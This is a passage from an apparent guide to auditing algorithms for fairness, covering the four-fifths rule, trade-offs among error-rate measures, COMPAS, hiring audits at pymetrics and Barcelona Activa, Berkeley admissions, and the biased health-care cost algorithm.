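The best-known threshold for an impact ratio comes from the same 1978 guidelines. If one race, sex or ethnic group has a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the procedure disproportionately harms that group. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruitment drive brought in an unusual set of applicants.

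The four-fifths ratio has never been a legal limit, according to Raghavan and Kim, though software developers often treat it as one. The agencies wanted a practical way to decide which employers to look at first. Courts have generally declined to adopt it as their test and rely more on significance tests such as Fisher's, with cut-offs of 10%, 5% or 1%. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, the legal term for disproportionate harm from a neutral practice. Raghavan and Kim add that the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), a document on hiring software, again described the ratio as a rule of thumb and no substitute for a significance test.

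The guidelines don't cover age or disability. The ratio between the shop chain's interview rates for older and younger applicants is 0.5, which is alarming but has no official standing under the guidelines.

The future of disparate-impact rules is in doubt even for race and sex. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that they are unconstitutional. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that forbids job discrimination. The opinion argues mainly that employers who can be held liable for unequal results, whatever their intent, will make decisions by race to avoid being sued. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends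 the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that this test suits software that can reject qualified people for reasons no one can explain.

The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would withdraw the guidelines from January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Title VII would not change. The National Law Review explains that an employer whose procedure has a disparate impact would still have to justify it, but would lose the agencies' accepted method for doing so. An assessor can therefore still treat 0.8 as a reason to ask further questions, provided that the report also gives the interval and doesn't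 call the figure a legal standard.

### Why fairness measures conflict

In the hiring example, the false negative rates and predictive values match across groups, but the selection rates and false positive rates differ because the base rates are unequal.

Take a group of N people, a share p of whom have the predicted outcome. The tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so

TP = (1 − FNR) × p × N.

The definition of PPV is TP ÷ (TP + FP), which rearranges to

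FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p) × N people who lack the outcome. Substituting the two lines above gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal for both groups. Their false positive rates must then differ whenever p differs, unless the predictions are perfect.

Suppose a tool flags people as likely to reoffend. In each of two groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 30% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.3). In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 50%, it flags 350 of the 500 people who reoffend. Since 60% of its flags are right, it must also flag about 233 of the 500 who don't, a false positive rate of 47%. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 30%, it flags 210 of the 300 who reoffend and 140 of the 700 who don't, a false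 positive rate of 20%.

The designers could lower the first group's false positive rate to 20% and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. They could instead set the false positive rate at 20% and the false negative rate at 30% in both groups. Then 78% of flagged people in the first group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the second, so a judge should interpret the same flag differently for each group.

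Better predictions reduce the conflict but don't eliminate it. With a PPV of 0.9 and the same FNR, the two groups' false positive rates fall to about 8% and 3%. The gap drops from 27 percentage points to about four, but the first group's rate is still more than twice the second's.

### The COMPAS dispute

The formula became well known through an argument over COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives criminal defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. It reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk, and it called the tool biased. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp replied that the scores were calibrated, because Black and white defendants with the same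 score reoffended at about the same rate.

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used ProPublica's data to show how both findings could be true:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

Putting these figures into the formula gives a PPV of about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. With nearly equal PPVs and base rates of 51% and 39%, some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently made the same observation at about the same time.

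The 2016 paper treats equal PPV as a consequence of calibration, but PPV can differ between groups even when every score is calibrated, because a high-risk label covers several scores. Suppose 50% of people with a score of 6 reoffend and 70% of those with a 9, in both groups. If the people labeled high-risk in one group are split evenly between the two scores, that group's PPV is 60%. If 80% of those labeled high-risk in the other group have a 9 and the rest have a 6, its PPV is 66%. A longer version, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), avoids the problem by stating the result for equal PPV directly.

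ProPublica's critics were right that its error rates did not show that the scores meant different things for different races, but unequal error rates can still do harm when scores are calibrated. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives one penalty to people labeled low-risk and a harsher one to people labeled high-risk. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap in average penalty between the races equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk label meant 12 extra months in custody, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants.

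Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap, at least among defendants charged with misdemeanours, the least serious category. Chouldechova found that false positive rates in this group still differed considerably between Black and white defendants with similar numbers of prior offences.

Some tools identify people likely to reoffend in order to offer them support rather than punish them. If such a tool had the same error rates, the 48% false negative rate for white defendants would be the worrying figure, because nearly half of those who went on to reoffend would have missed out on support. All these calculations also assume that recorded reoffending rates are accurate, although police records are an imperfect measure of crime.

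### Choosing a measure

A measure's popularity among researchers is a weak guide to whether to choose it. Barr and colleagues found 21 studies from January 2023 to early March 2024 that measured the fairness of a machine learning model. Eleven used equal opportunity, ten statistical parity, eight equalized odds, three predictive parity and two calibration. Barr and colleagues note that the popular measures are easy to calculate from the four cells, but that their effectiveness is controversial where the recorded base rates are wrong.

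Regulation leaves much of the choice open. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to document performance for specific groups, but Barr and colleagues point out that it defines neither bias nor fairness. New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools are more detailed but apply only to hiring. To fill the gap, Barr and colleagues propose a flowchart with twelve criteria, including the kinds of bias present in the data. In *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook for British civil servants, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) likewise hold that no single definition of fairness suits every use. They have project teams practise matching definitions to cases and write a "fairness position statement".

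Most of these choices depend on who is harmed by an error and how far the assessor trusts the recorded outcomes. When a positive prediction leads to punishment, false positive rates deserve the most attention, and when it leads to a job or medical care, false negative rates do. If a judge or doctor reads the score itself, calibration matters because a score should mean the same thing for every group. If the assessor doubts the recorded outcomes, selection rates are safer because they don't rely on those outcomes, but they can't show whether the right people were selected.

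A measure that is good for detecting problems can be a poor target. Raghavan and Kim accept comparing selection rates to diagnose harm after the fact, but warn that developers who build a model to satisfy this comparison can game the result. In the hiring example, the vendor could raise the impact ratio to exactly 0.8 by selecting 15 more people from B at random. Only about two of those 15 would be among the 120 capable people in B whom the tool overlooked. Raghavan and Kim recommend that developers combine several measures while building the model, because they usually have more information than a court does later, including outcomes for their test data. For this tool, an assessor would report the impact ratio together with the false negative rates, which the random selections would barely change.

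## Choosing the job, stage and comparison to measure

Screening software often serves many jobs, and hiring usually takes several steps. The impact ratio can differ between jobs and between steps, so an assessor has to decide where to calculate it. Even a correct calculation can miss a large gap if it covers the wrong job or step.

Suppose a company uses one vendor's software to screen applicants for warehouse jobs and finance jobs. For each kind of job, 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply.

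| | Selected from A | Selected from B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) | 1.5 |
| Finance | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) | 0.5 |
| Both together | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) | 1.0 |

The total of 1.0 shows that the software does not select fewer people from B overall. But B's finance applicants are half as likely to get through as A's, and they gain nothing when the software picks other members of B for the warehouse. A's warehouse applicants are also at a disadvantage, since they get through at only two-thirds of B's rate.

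### Separate jobs: the pymetrics study

Something similar happened with software from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

The games were meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. An average position received about 2,400 applications, so an employer was unlikely to look at applicants who weren't recommended.

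Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. Pymetrics's own researchers had reported a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions they could test (10.62%), and on Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.32%).

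Those 82 positions received 25.87% of all the applications that Black applicants made. This share is much larger than 10.62% because these positions averaged about 490 applications each from Black applicants, while the other tested positions averaged no more than about 170. Positions with more applications were also more likely to pass the significance test.

The 25.87% is a share of applications, not people. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports it as 26% of Black applicants, but 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. The share of people is higher because one such application is enough to count a person. For example, if one person applies only to an affected position, and another applies to one affected position and three unaffected ones, two of the five applications are to affected positions, but both people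 are counted.

If the models had recommended Black applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the number is 29,320. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham that the pattern was roughly like a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs. But the gaps only partly cancelled out across jobs, since Black applicants also had the lowest overall rate of the four groups.

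There was reason to expect such differences, because each pymetrics client chose which of its employees the model should learn from. The pooled figure is therefore an average over hundreds of models. Grouping the positions by broad occupation still hid most of the problem, since the average ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. American guidelines also treat each job separately, although official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to merge data from different jobs and employers.

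About 62% of applicants in the study didn't identify themselves as belonging to any of the four racial groups. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the work, and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Their results are therefore evidence of adverse impact, which may or may not be illegal. Software that reads CVs could produce larger or smaller gaps between groups than software that scores games.

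For someone looking for work, the whole job search may matter more than any one position. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each decision were an independent draw at the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and still found more people rejected everywhere than chance would explain. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a bad session could count against the same person at several employers. Without data on ability, the researchers couldn't tell how many of these people were poor candidates. Either way, a ratio calculated separately for each position would not reveal the pattern, because it doesn't link a person's results across employers.

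### Separate stages: the Barcelona audit

A gap at one stage of hiring can disappear by the next. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that finds candidates for employers. When an employer sends a vacancy, an agency analyst turns it into filters and keywords, searches the commercial platform TalentClue, reviews the resulting profiles and sends the employer a shortlist. The audit used about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

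Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's. The shortlisting rates varied much more by type of job:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
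| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Equal hiring rates do not cancel out unequal shortlisting. Suppose analysts shortlist 100 of 1,000 men and 80 of 1,000 women, and employers hire 20 men and 20 women. The overall hiring rates are equal, but employers have hired a quarter of the shortlisted women and a fifth of the shortlisted men. These figures are consistent both with employers favouring women and with women having had to be stronger candidates to reach the shortlist.

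The Barcelona figures of 0.93 and 0.786 cover different vacancies as well as different stages. The first includes all vacancies, while the second includes only those with mid-range salaries. The hiring figure is also based on weaker records, because the agency doesn't systematically find out what happens after it sends a shortlist.

Other comparisons also showed gaps. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women, the widest gap between the sexes in any age group. They shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates but only 5.80% of those from other EU countries. They shortlisted 3.51% of non-binary candidates, less than a third of the rate for men, though that is only ten of 285 records. The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, its searches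 may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank over time, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period. Halving both sexes' rates would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, without changing the ratio between them, so women's relative position probably improved.

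Galdón-Clavell had no data on candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records did not give a gender. The audit could not determine how much of each gap came from the candidates, the platform or the analysts. It does show that the hiring total was a poor guide to what happened at shortlisting, the stage the agency controls.

### What to hold constant

Dividing the data can also make a gap disappear, as in a well-known set of admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley. These are the figures for six graduate departments:

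| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 520 | 60% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| Total | 2,651 | 44% | 1,835 | 30% |

In most departments, women did about as well as men or better, even though the total suggests that the university favoured men. About half the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which together admitted 63% of their applicants. The other four departments together admitted 26%.

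Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, use these figures to explain a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a protected group's share of the people who get a good outcome with its share of those who get a bad one, among people who have some attribute R in common. At Berkeley, R is the department, and

A_R = women admitted ÷ everyone admitted,
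D_R = women rejected ÷ everyone rejected,

counting only people who applied to that department. A disparity exists where D_R is greater than A_R. Without the condition, women were 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected, which is a clear disparity. Wachter and colleagues then average the departments' figures, weighting each department by its number of applicants. On this basis women were 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a slight difference in their favour.

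Holding department constant makes sense if the accusation is that admissions staff marked women down. It is less suitable if the accusation is that the university gave too few places to the subjects women wanted to study, because the difference between departments is then part of the complaint.

Holding a factor constant can also hide discrimination completely. A firm might employ 400 men and 400 women. In sales, 300 men and 100 women work, and half of each sex get a bonus. In customer support, 100 men and 300 women work, and a tenth of each sex get one. Altogether, 160 men (40%) and 80 women (20%) get a bonus, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.5. Within each department the ratio is 1, and conditional demographic disparity is zero. If employees chose their own departments, their choices may explain the gap. If a manager put men in sales because he thought customers preferred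 them, he discriminated when he assigned departments, and comparing men and women only within departments hides this. The bonus figures are the same in both cases, so an assessor has to find out who chose each employee's department.

Barcelona's salary bands raise the same problem. Vacancies matched with women paid on average €1,147 less than those matched with men, and they paid less in 15 of 20 sectors. Analysts did the matching, as Galdón-Clavell points out, so candidates' preferences are not an obvious explanation. Comparing men and women within one salary band leaves out any disadvantage women suffered in the matching. But men and women in the same band may have had different experience, which could fairly explain some of the gap at shortlisting. The ratio of 0.786 could therefore overstate or understate the unfairness.

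Before holding a factor constant, an assessor should ask whether it is a good reason for the decision and whether the organisation helped to produce it. A nursing licence is a good reason to prefer one applicant for a nursing job, and the hospital does not normally decide who has one. Job grade is a more doubtful factor when the employer decides who gets promoted. In doubtful cases, the assessor should report the gap both with and without the factor.

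### How European courts choose comparisons

Wachter and colleagues argue that European equality law deliberately leaves such choices to judges. Most cases about software are likely to involve indirect discrimination, roughly the European counterpart of disparate impact. The person suing must compare a protected group with others in a similar situation, but the law doesn't specify how to define either group.

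One choice is which geographic area the figures should cover. The European Court of Justice rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied to the whole of Germany. A German court accepted figures for Bavaria alone in a case about a rule for Bavarian civil servants. Online recruitment makes this choice harder because the people affected by an Amazon advertisement, for example, might be everyone who could have seen it, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants.

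Judges also decide how large a gap has to be to count. In a British case, employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal, and 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court considered the difference too small. Women met the condition at 0.89 times the rate of men, but 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men had no protection, so women were 38% more likely to lack it.

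Wachter and colleagues regard these as moral and political choices that depend on the facts of each case. A developer who writes a fixed threshold into software takes over a decision that belongs to a court. They conclude that fairness "cannot and arguably should not be automated". They also see a drawback in leaving so much open, since courts have contradicted one another and companies can choose whichever test makes them look best. Judges have often relied on common sense to recognise discrimination, but this works less well for software because rejected applicants seldom know how other applicants fared.

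They therefore propose that courts receive the same standard statistics in every case but still make the judgment themselves. Conditional demographic disparity would show the size of a gap, and judges would decide which factors to hold constant and whether the gap is legal. This division of labour is persuasive because some of the courts' own tests are statistically poor. Judges have often asked whether the protected group makes up a large majority of the people harmed. By that test, even Berkeley's unadjusted total looks acceptable, since women were only 46% of those rejected. The test works even less well for small minorities. A ban on beards at work would affect nearly all observant Sikh men, but they make up only about 2% of British men with facial hair.

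### A rule for choosing, and the risk of slicing too finely

An assessor usually has to choose a comparison long before a case reaches court. A workable rule is to measure each point where one model or decision-maker chooses among people who want the same thing. That means each position for pymetrics and shortlisting for similar vacancies for Barcelona Activa, with employers' hiring decisions measured separately. The comparison should include everyone the decision could have affected, which in Barcelona might include older jobseekers who never appeared in the records.

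The rule allows some pooling. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served positions at more than one company, and combining those positions would give a larger sample for testing each model. But the assessor should check the separate results first, because even a weighted average can hide gaps that run in opposite directions. In the warehouse and finance example, the averaging method from the Berkeley case puts group B at 47% of those selected and 49% of those rejected, which looks almost equal.

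Anyone who divides the data often enough will find a group that appears disadvantaged by chance, and the pymetrics results show how serious this problem is. At first, 136 positions (17.6%) appeared to have adverse impact on Black applicants and 46 (6.1%) on Hispanic applicants. Bommasani and colleagues then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the positive results below 5%. This left 82 positions for Black applicants and six for Hispanic applicants. Chance probably explains many of the 40 discarded gaps for Hispanic applicants, although some may have been real. It should account for only about four of the 82 that remain for Black applicants.

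The correction doesn't allow for the luck involved in comparing each group with the highest rate. But that luck would affect all groups, and only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants after the correction, so it is unlikely to explain most of the 82.

In Barcelona, the gaps for mid-salary and full-time jobs had p-values below 0.001, so they remain significant after a simple correction for 50 comparisons. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the usual tests assume independent records, and the same candidate could appear in many of them.

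Dividing data into small groups can also conceal discrimination. Wachter and colleagues describe a "divide and conquer" defence, in which a company accused of disadvantaging women splits them into groups such as Black women, white women and Asian women until no group is a majority of the people harmed. Small samples can similarly keep significance tests from detecting discrimination. More than half of the pymetrics positions did not qualify for the test of adverse impact on Black applicants, so nobody knows how many of those positions had a real gap.

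Wachter and colleagues prefer a combined test to a search through every possible group when nobody has a convincing reason in advance to test a particular one. The same principle applies to jobs and stages. At pymetrics, there was a reason in advance to test positions separately, because each client had chosen its own employees as examples for the model.

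## Checking whether the system predicts the right thing

An assessor can choose the right job, stage and comparison and still miss a bias, because most tests compare a system's predictions with a recorded outcome. If that outcome is the wrong thing to predict, a system that predicts it accurately can still pass.

Suppose a hospital runs a support programme for its sickest patients and uses predicted spending to choose them. Patients in group A receive 100 units of spending for every 100 units of medical need. Patients in group B have more trouble getting appointments and receive only 70. A patient in B must therefore have about 143 units of medical need (100 ÷ 0.7) to get the same score as a patient in A with 100.

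The programme takes everyone with predicted spending of at least 100, and the predictions are perfect:

| Units of need | Patients in A | Spending on each | Patients in B | Spending on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 105 |
| 120 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 84 |
| 50 | 800 | 50 | 700 | 35 |

The programme accepts 200 of the 1,000 patients in each group, so the impact ratio is 1. Everyone it accepts later costs at least 100 units and nobody it rejects does, so the error rates also match. But 200 people in A and 300 in B need at least 100 units of care, and the programme accepts all of those in A while rejecting 100 of those in B. No test that uses only scores, spending and group membership can identify those 100 patients.

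### The health-care algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known real case. It covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital used a commercial algorithm to find candidates for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. Press coverage summarised in KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) named Optum as the seller.

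Each year the algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending from the previous year's insurance claims, using diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Outside researchers can rarely see a commercial algorithm's inputs and target. Obermeyer and colleagues had both, along with the scores and the patients' later costs and health, so they could test calibration on each outcome. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

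The score predicted health poorly. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated from earlier medical studies that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

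Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including transport, work, childcare, doctors' prejudices and patients' distrust of the health system, but could not separate these with their data.

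An assessor who compared only selection rates would have wrongly concluded that the algorithm disadvantaged white patients. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients qualified automatically in a given year.

### What the 46.5% figure measures

In the study's most quoted result, a simulation that removed the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers took a white patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill.

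Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the algorithm well as "competently predicting the wrong thing", but they attribute the 46.5% to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When Obermeyer and colleagues actually trained new models on different targets, the change was smaller. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

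| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The difference probably arises partly because the simulation used patients' known health, which a model has to predict. The simulation also moved only Black patients up, while a ranking by illness would also move up sick white patients from below the cut-off. The 46.5% therefore measures how unequal the original ranking was, and the 26.7% better indicates what a hospital could expect from a new target. With the new target, the Black share still nearly doubled, and the model captured about three-quarters as much of the total cost as the cost model did.

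Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%.

The finding holds beyond one hospital. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. In written testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) said the problem affects a family of algorithms in the public and private sectors. The industry's progress was still under discussion in June 2026, when Obermeyer spoke about it on *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from KFF, an American health policy organisation. A hospital that owns such a tool can start by asking the vendor exactly which recorded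 quantity the tool predicts.

### Checking a measure against its construct

Psychologists and political scientists have methods for measuring things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts these methods to computer systems. An assessor first writes down the construct being measured, here the need for care, and the assumptions that connect it to the recorded quantity. The assessor then checks the measure's reliability and several kinds of validity. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree.

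Reliability means that similar inputs at different times give similar results, provided the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whose effectiveness score rose from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year. For the health-care algorithm, an assessor could score the same patients on claims from January to December and again on claims from April to March. Large changes among people whose health was stable would suggest the score depends on when bills arrive. But a reliable score can still be wrong, for example if it understates B's need by 30% every year. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, explains that random errors affect reliability and systematic errors affect validity.

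A system has face validity if its results look plausible. Spending looks like a plausible measure of medical need because sick people usually cost more to treat. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that cost is an efficient summary of someone's needs and is available in many datasets. Plausible scores are only weak evidence that a system predicts the right thing, though implausible ones are a reason to stop.

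A measure has content validity if it covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. Spending lacks it because it omits care that patients needed but never received, and includes the effects of access and price. An assessor can often find such problems without any data by listing reasons why two equally ill people might have different bills. Content validity also covers the form of the relationship between the measure and the construct. The hospital in the opening example assumed that a unit of spending meant the same amount of need in both groups.

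A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct that have already been validated. Spending and the number of chronic conditions correlate strongly overall, but comparing the groups separately reveals a problem that the overall correlation hides. Agreement can also come from a flaw that both measures share. The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost, so tools with the same mistaken target could all have done well. Jacobs and Wallach give the same warning about COMPAS, whose scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that treats arrests as crimes.

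Testing discriminant validity means checking whether the measure is picking up something else. Jacobs and Wallach point out that only 18% of the patients the algorithm identified were Black, which they think contradicts what one would expect given the poorer health of Black Americans. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because Black patients made up only 12% of the sample. The $1,801 gap is much stronger evidence, because it is between patients with the same number of conditions and so shows that spending varies with race even when this measure of illness is the same.

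Predictive validity is the extent to which a measure predicts related facts that did not go into it. Checking it differs from the usual accuracy test on new patients, which would only compare predicted spending with actual spending. The algorithm's inputs did not include blood pressure or blood sugar readings. If the score measured need equally well for everyone, Black and white patients with equal scores should have had similar readings, but they did not. Jacobs and Wallach separately list hypothesis validity, the extent to which a measure supports established theories about the construct, but they accept that it overlaps with predictive validity.

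Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. Here, sicker Black patients lost places to healthier white ones. The effects could also build up. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management increases some kinds of spending, such as spending on primary care. If so, patients who get into the programme may look needier in next year's records, while those left out continue to show low spending.

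### What becomes testable and what remains a judgment

The suspicion that spending understates some people's need begins as a contextual one. It comes from knowing how patients get care, and the algorithm's own performance figures gave no hint of it. Once an assessor has a second measure of need, it becomes an ordinary statistical comparison. Other suspicions about the programme convert less completely:

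| Suspicion | What an assessor can measure | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Spending understates some groups' need | Illness at equal scores | Which illnesses count, and how much |
| The sickest patients may not benefit most | Results of a trial at different levels of need | How to compare a large benefit for one person with small benefits for several |
| The programme's real aim is to save money | Whether it reduces spending | Whether savings should decide who gets help |

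The second row concerns the industry-wide assumption that people with the greatest needs will benefit most. Suppose a patient with 143 units of need would gain 10 healthy days from the programme, and a patient with 100 units would gain 20. Researchers could measure those gains in a randomised trial, but the trial wouldn't show whether the last place should go to the sicker patient or to the one who would gain more.

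The manufacturer's choice looks more reasonable if the aim was to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this was part of the aim. But evidence on such programmes suggests that they don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing emergencies. If so, avoidable costs would have been a better target even for a hospital that cared only about its budget. An assessor can therefore criticise the label without first settling what the goal should be.

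Jacobs and Wallach want people to separate disputes about how to measure an agreed construct from disputes about which construct, and which values, should count. They object to conducting the second kind in mathematics, because that makes it harder for the people a system affects to join in. The separation is useful, but some choices involve both kinds of dispute. Counting chronic conditions, for example, gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure, which is partly a medical choice and partly a moral one.

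Many organisations do not define the construct. Littrell (2026), in *Most AI health equity guidance is general and U.S.-based, Georgetown review finds*, reports that only 22 articles in a review of guidance on AI and health equity defined health equity. The review's lead author said the lack of a definition could steer resources towards the most advantaged groups.

### Fairness corrections when the label is wrong

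Most fairness corrections take the recorded outcomes as true, so they can fail or backfire when those outcomes are biased. In the opening example, equalising error rates would change nothing, because the error rates measured against spending are already equal. Equalising selection rates would change nothing either. At the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, equalising selection rates would have reduced the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to about 12%, even though Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores.

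Correcting calibration can do harm too. Suppose the hospital in the example replaces its model with one that uses each patient's need but not the patient's group. The new model predicts the average spending at each level of need, which is 120 for patients who need 150 units, 102 for those who need 120, and 43 for the rest. With the cut-off still at 100, the programme now takes all 500 people with high needs. But the model fails a calibration test on spending, because among patients with a score of 102, those in A cost 120 and those in B cost 84. If an engineer corrected this by adding group membership as an input, the spending predictions would be perfect again, and the programme would turn away the same 100 people in B as before.

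There is some evidence of this effect in practice. Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme mainly for older people, adjusts its payments to insurers using a formula based on expected spending. *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that adding indicators for marginalised groups to such a formula can reinforce inequities already in the spending data. It adds that few studies had examined fair regression, a family of methods that aim to predict well both overall and within each group. The evidence on correcting predictions when the labels are biased is therefore suggestive but limited.

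Leaving out group membership does not fix the problem either, since the commercial algorithm already excluded race. Changing the label worked better. Obermeyer and colleagues and the manufacturer kept the same patients, inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess of 48,772 chronic conditions among Black patients fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence for changing the label, although success was measured by the count of chronic conditions, which is close to what the new index predicted. A test against blood pressure or hospital admissions would have been more independent.

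### When no better label exists

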